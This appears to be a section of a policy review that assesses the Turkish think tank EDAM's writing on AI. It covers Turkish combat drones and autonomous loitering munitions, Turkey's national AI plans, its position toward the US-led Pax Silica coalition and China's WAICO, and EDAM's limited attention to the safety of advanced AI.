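EDAM's defence research started from a different concern, how Turkey could use AI to gain power. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir (2018), in *The Rising Drone Power*, argue that Turkey had fallen behind in the industrial age. It was not a leading maker of fighter jets and had to wait until the 2010s for its own main battle tank project. But a change in military technology gives latecomers an opening, as gunpowder once did, and Turkey was already among the most successful makers of armed tactical drones.

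Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir's main example is the Bayraktar TB2, a drone that carries precision munitions from the Turkish manufacturer Roketsan. Turkey used it in Operation Olive Branch, its 2018 offensive in northern Syria. They credit drones with keeping Turkish casualties down. They also think combat gave Turkish companies an advantage over competitors, because commanders could tell engineers directly what worked.

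Later wars supported the forecast. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones and other equipment from Turkey helped Azerbaijan recapture much of the territory it had lost to Armenia, according to Crisis Group (2024), a conflict-prevention organisation. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, adds that Turkish drones played an important part in Ukraine's resistance to Russia. Sainz (2026) reports in *Turkey's Drone Industry* that by January 2026 the TB2 had made its manufacturer, Baykar, a leader in the world market. Before the 2026 NATO summit in Ankara, a group of young foreign policy specialists writing in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Drones in the Age of Modern Warfare* called for a German and European drone partnership with Turkey.

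Combat experience only partly explains Turkey's success. Sainz emphasises state support and earlier sanctions, which pushed Turkey to build its own weapons. This success has also had drawbacks. Sainz finds that the industry strengthens Erdoğan's authority at home and makes client states dependent on Turkey for years. PRIO notes the controversy over the use of Turkish drones in Ethiopia, in Libya and on the border between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

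### Swarms and human control

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir thought Turkey would have to go beyond remote-controlled drones. They were especially interested in swarms, in which many robots follow simple local rules and coordinate without a central commander, as ants and birds do. The United States had already tested a swarm of 103 small drones that adjusted their formation in flight. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir saw similar potential in Alpagu and Kargu, two Turkish loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Azerbaijan had used Israeli loitering munitions effectively against Armenian forces in April 2016, and the pair advised Turkey to develop larger, longer-range versions instead of leaving these weapons to special forces.

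They also advised Turkey to make different unmanned systems work together, starting with ground vehicles and drones. In a more recent demonstration, in October 2024, another aircraft controlled the Turkish drone Anka-3 in flight, according to *How Baykar and TAI Are Outpacing the West in Autonomous Air Combat* (2026), a post on a defence blog. The post calls this a world first for a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft, but crews of American Apache helicopters had controlled drones in flight years earlier. The demonstration also fell well short of a swarm, because someone in the other aircraft was still in command.

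Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir predicted that people "may not be the only decision-makers" in wars in the coming decades. The Kargu soon became a well-known test of that prediction. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons, including the Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu had selected and killed someone on its own.

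AI has since become part of targeting in a less visible way. *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations*, published by SETA, an Ankara think tank close to the government, traces AI's use from analysing intelligence and identifying targets in Ukraine to a direct role in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, in Gaza and then on a larger scale in Iran. A person may still approve each strike, but with little time to question the software's recommendation. The 2018 prediction therefore looks sound, although software that helps people choose targets has done as much to fulfil it as robots that act alone.

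A RAND study of July 2025 found that AI was unlikely to lead to big new wars and might even make international relations more stable, according to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*. That is somewhat reassuring about wars between major powers, but it is little guide to smaller conflicts like those that made Turkish drones well known.

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir proposed that Turkey adopt a national AI strategy and a separate strategy for robotic warfare. They also proposed a research centre, possibly at the National Defence University, that would bring together engineers, biologists and specialists in war. The centre would run war games and have a branch for law and military ethics. Turkey adopted its first national AI strategy in 2021, when many other governments were doing the same.

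They also said bluntly that think tanks like their own were not set up to influence the international debate on autonomous weapons. Kasapoğlu has since joined that debate outside EDAM with *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens* (2025), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The paper treats war as chiefly a matter of cognition and compares military tasks to functions of the brain, developing the interest in neuroscience that he and Kırdemir had shown in 2018.

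## Where does EDAM think Turkey should stand in the international AI order?

EDAM wants Turkey close to the American side of the AI economy but free to deal with others. It sets out this view most fully in a July 2026 paper on Pax Silica, a coalition the US State Department launched in December 2025 to organise AI supply chains among trusted partners. The paper leans towards Turkey joining but doesn't quite recommend it. An earlier EDAM paper, by an opposition politician, is about the position of middle powers more generally.

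### Turkey's own plans

Turkey's first national AI strategy, covering 2021 to 2025, aimed to raise AI's contribution to GDP to 5% and employment in the field to 50,000 people. Two EDAM researchers had called for a national strategy in 2018, but EDAM doesn't seem to have published a paper devoted to the one Turkey adopted.

Its successor is the AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which President Erdoğan announced on 13 June 2026. The plan aims to reach one gigawatt of data centre capacity by 2030 and to train 10,000 advanced AI specialists and 100,000 practitioners who can apply AI at work. According to *The Technopolar World Divides* (Akıllı, 2026), an analysis from the think tank SETA, Turkey also aims to devote at least 2% of public investment budgets to AI projects and raise $10 billion for AI and cloud services under its own control. The government also presented Bilge, a Turkish large language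 model.

The $10 billion would cover little more than the construction of one gigawatt of new data centres, which would take $9 billion to $10 billion at the building costs EDAM cites in its cloud paper. Turkey already has some of that capacity, but such estimates usually leave out the AI chips, which can cost more than the building. Turkey would have to import the chips, so even its domestic plan depends on which foreign suppliers will sell to it.

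### Dalgın on middle powers

In November 2024, EDAM published *Artificial Intelligence and Middle Powers* (Dalgın 2024), with a note that the views are the author's alone. Burak Dalgın, the member of parliament who spoke about AI at that year's Bodrum roundtable, argues that middle powers lack both the resources that let the United States and China shape their own future and the ability of small states such as Singapore to change course quickly.

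Dalgın's figures for Turkey show why he finds its position awkward. It has 22 million people under 18 and the world's 18th largest economy, but it ranks 72nd in GDP per person, and high technology makes up only 3% of its exports. On the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, Turkey scores 0.54 and ranks 50th of 174 countries, compared with averages of 0.68 for advanced economies and 0.46 for emerging ones. The economy has grown by almost 5% a year for four decades, but little of that growth has come from higher productivity. Dalgın hopes AI will change this and let Turkey leap ahead instead of chasing richer countries.

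He divides sovereignty into three layers. At the global level, technology companies and international organisations have reach but no mandate to make laws. National governments, at least in democracies, have that mandate but lack the reach and do not control the algorithms. Individuals are supposed to be sovereign citizens, but algorithms increasingly influence what they read, buy and believe.

Dalgın proposes treating sovereignty as a "trust architecture". He does not define the term precisely, but says that it should change with the technology, cover every field that AI affects and involve as many interested parties as possible. For the institutions, he draws on the Carnegie scholars Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expect many overlapping bodies to govern AI. Some would admit every state, others only like-minded ones, and some would include companies and civil society. Turkey could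 gain from this, since it already belongs to several international groups and could raise an issue wherever it has the most support. But the United States, China and the largest companies could do the same, and they can afford to send experts to every meeting.

He names three dangers:

- **Techno-autocracy:** a state watches its citizens constantly, and rates, rewards and punishes them.
- **Big Tech dominance:** companies that exist to maximise shareholder value make decisions that belong to parliaments.
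- **Anarchy:** deepfakes, identity theft, disinformation and copyright infringement spread unchecked.

A government with enough power to stop deepfakes and discipline platforms also has more tools for surveillance. Dalgın recognises this and compares regulation to a medicine that becomes poisonous at the wrong dose, but he doesn't explain how to find the right one. Ergun's 2018 proposal was more useful on this point because it assigned oversight of surveillance to an independent body. Dalgın also suggests that AI could help set benchmark interest rates, but he is vague about who would answer for mistakes.

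Parliament was setting up a research commission on AI around the time Dalgın's paper came out. There is no evidence that the commission heard EDAM or cited its work. Dalgın could raise his ideas in parliament himself, but that would reflect his own influence more than EDAM's.

### What Pax Silica offers

EDAM's *ABD'nin Pax Silica İnisiyatifi* (2026) deals with a more immediate choice. Ülgen wrote it in Turkish with Ceyla Karabulut, an undergraduate at Georgetown University.

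EDAM's argument starts from how few companies and countries control each step of the AI supply chain. A handful of countries mine and refine most of the gallium, germanium, cobalt and rare earths. Nvidia is central to chip design, the Dutch company ASML dominates the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes a very large share of AI chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold much of the cloud market. Data centres need a steady supply of electricity and water. Trouble at any of these points can delay everything after it, and slow customs and conflicting export rules add to the delays.

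Pax Silica has several new tools for dealing with this. A fund of about $250 million would provide initial financing for projects and attract other investors. A package of about $200 million would spread trusted devices and AI software in the Indo-Pacific. A "concierge" service helps partners buy American AI hardware and software faster, and a scheme called Pax Pass would speed up shipments through the Panama Canal. The coalition also plans a training programme with Stanford University for chip manufacturing executives and an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres in the Philippines.

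At Turkish building costs, the whole fund would pay for less than 30 megawatts of data centre capacity, about 3% of Turkey's target for 2030. It could achieve more if private investors also contributed, but in December 2026 Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* still called the fund "proposed" and raised questions about its financing and oversight.

Karabulut and Ülgen point out that the coalition's members are unequal. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have the most profitable technology, while other members mainly supply minerals, energy or labour. Those four are likely to set the agenda and keep more of the profit. Some worker and farmer groups in the Philippines already fear that outsiders' priorities will come before local ones in the new zone. The coalition's documents also contain little on water use and climate, and its goals lack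 measurable indicators and binding enforcement.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports similar criticism of the coalition as non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it. A non-binding agreement would demand less of Turkey, but the United States would also have no firm obligation to supply chips or models in return.

### The case for joining

Turkey's current status in the Pax Silica coalition is less clear than EDAM suggests. Karabulut and Ülgen write that Turkey is an observer and has said it wants full membership, but they cite no source for either statement. Akıllı reports only that Turkey signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the coalition's June 2026 summit in Washington, but not the Pax Silica Declaration, which full members sign. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*,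 the statement supports joint research, cooperation on trusted chip supplies and regulation that favours innovation.

The two accounts may be compatible. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) announced that Estonia had become an observer on the same day that it signed the coalition's AI statement, and Turkey may have done the same. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, counts 25 signatories to the declaration by August, up from seven at the launch. By early December, there was no sign that Turkey had joined them.

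EDAM argues that Turkey should join the American-led system because staying out could harm its AI companies, and because membership could protect Turkey when Washington limits access to advanced AI. As precedents for such limits, Karabulut and Ülgen cite a Biden-era list of countries with which American companies could share advanced models and recent restrictions on access to models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable.

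The first precedent supports their concern. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies and partners easy access to advanced chips but limited access for most other countries, including Turkey, even though it is in NATO. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, so a place on one president's list may mean little under the next. The political scientist Ian Bremmer similarly asks in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) whether governments want to bet on Trump policies that may not last.

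Pax Silica already existed at the time of the second precedent, which could therefore have directly tested EDAM's argument. The argument would be much stronger if members had kept access to Claude Fable while other countries lost it, but Karabulut and Ülgen do not make that comparison. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the EU had stressed digital sovereignty after "the Anthropic decision", apparently a reference to the same limits. This suggests even close partners felt exposed.

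### The costs, and "measured engagement"

Joining Pax Silica could make Turkey more dependent on American suppliers and on standards set largely in Washington. It could also make it harder for Turkey to take part in groups led by China. As evidence, Karabulut and Ülgen mention that Turkey was not invited to a recent meeting of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This is weak evidence that joining would limit Turkey's access to such groups, because Turkey had not joined Pax Silica at the time.

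Losing access to Chinese technology could matter more than losing a seat at meetings. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so Turkish companies can use them without any agreement between governments. This may not last, because Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

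Karabulut and Ülgen call full technological sovereignty unrealistic for Turkey in the short term because the country depends on others for advanced chips, the equipment to make them and high-performance computing. Its strengths include military AI, its own language models and rare earth deposits, notably around Eskişehir. They advise Turkey to develop selected strengths, reduce its most critical dependencies and find more than one supplier or partner where it can.

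EDAM calls this approach flexible but measured engagement. Turkey would judge membership by its access to technology, the role of Turkish companies in projects, and how profits from minerals and data centres are divided. It would also consider the intellectual property terms, the export controls it would have to apply, and its freedom to work with other countries.

In practice, Turkey might offer partners rare earths from Eskişehir if they helped build a refinery there, but refuse a deal to export the ore. Karabulut and Ülgen argue that mining alone has little strategic value and that most of the gain comes from separating, refining and using the minerals. Turkey could also send executives to the chip manufacturing programme while continuing to develop a language model with the Organization of Turkic States. It would have more reason to hesitate if membership required it to stop buying Chinese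 equipment.

The paper offers sensible criteria but does not apply them. It does not estimate how many chips Turkey needs or how much business with China is at risk, or identify which Turkish companies might win contracts. Some of these figures are hard to produce for a coalition less than a year old, but the paper could have started with Turkey's technology imports from China. It also does not state whether clients of Ülgen's consultancy have an interest in the decision.

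### Would members be free to work with China?

Karabulut and Ülgen conclude that Pax Silica does not yet impose strict discipline on its members. EDAM's main evidence is India, which joined without a general ban on Chinese products in its AI supply chains and signed a separate minerals agreement with Brazil. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, says that a country with such wide interests has to deal with rivals at the same time. The United Arab Emirates has also kept its economic and technological ties with China.

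That was a fair reading in July 2026, but the US government was soon considering a stricter position. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI statement, including Turkey, according to Akıllı. The draft describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The letter was not a binding decision, and it had not been sent when Al Manassa reported on it later that month.

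The draft's objection is to membership of rival organisations, and India's example is weak evidence on that point because India trades with China but did not join WAICO. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, is a better test of how much freedom members have. India also has an enormous market and more bargaining power than Turkey, so Washington might tolerate behaviour from India that it would not accept from a smaller partner.

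In November 2026 ten countries, including India and the UAE, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that it aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). India and the UAE, EDAM's two examples of flexible members, have therefore moved closer to Washington on security. Most Pax Silica members did not sign, so Turkey could join Pax Silica and still be outside the group that works most closely on protecting technology.

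### SETA's alternative

In an analysis SETA published a month after EDAM's, Akıllı argues that Turkey should join neither bloc. Akıllı sees Pax Silica and WAICO, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as the two poles of a new order, and recommends "connected sovereignty", in which Turkey trades and cooperates with both while keeping control of its own data, algorithms and computing power.

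The argument draws on Turkey's experience as an American ally, which shows that an ally can withhold what it supplies. In 1962, Washington secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis. Two years later, President Johnson warned Turkey that its allies might not support it if it intervened in Cyprus. The United States imposed an arms embargo after Turkey's 1974 operation on the island. Akıllı wants Turkey to build its own AI, as it has built its own weapons. Akıllı also worries that foreign models shape how people understand the world, a concern close to Ülgen's work on political bias.

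Drones are an encouraging precedent, but advanced chips are much harder to make at home. Akıllı says the action plan would let public services and critical sectors run on "sovereign foundations" regardless of how the blocs control access. Turkish data centres running on imported chips would not provide that independence once Turkey needed to replace the chips or wanted more. EDAM is more realistic about this dependence on imports.

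Akıllı and EDAM also disagree about what Turkey is doing now. Akıllı thinks Turkey's absence from the Pax Silica Declaration probably reflects a deliberate strategy, and says Turkey has engaged with both sides. EDAM says the government wants full membership in Pax Silica and that China did not invite Turkey to the WAICO meeting. If both claims are right, Turkey's position between the blocs looks much less like a choice. The government could settle whether it wants full membership by publishing any application it has made to join Pax Silica.

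### The safety of advanced AI

EDAM has written very little about the risk of advanced AI systems causing serious harm through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Karabulut and Ülgen mention AI safety once, in a list of fields that lack skilled workers, and the Turkish word they use can also mean security. Dalgın quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people have no experience of things smarter than themselves. He also presents Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park as a way for a middle power to gain influence. But he warns that too much regulation in the name of safety could hold back innovation, and he proposes no safety measures for advanced models.

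This leaves a gap in EDAM's advice on access. If Turkey obtains the most capable American models, someone has to decide whether a ministry, a bank or a power company can use them safely, and what to do if a model helps an attacker. The action plan includes AI test laboratories, which could do some of this work. EDAM's 2015 study of the Akkuyu nuclear plant examined who could reach the control systems and who would respond to an attack, and the same questions would be a good start for a paper on advanced AI.
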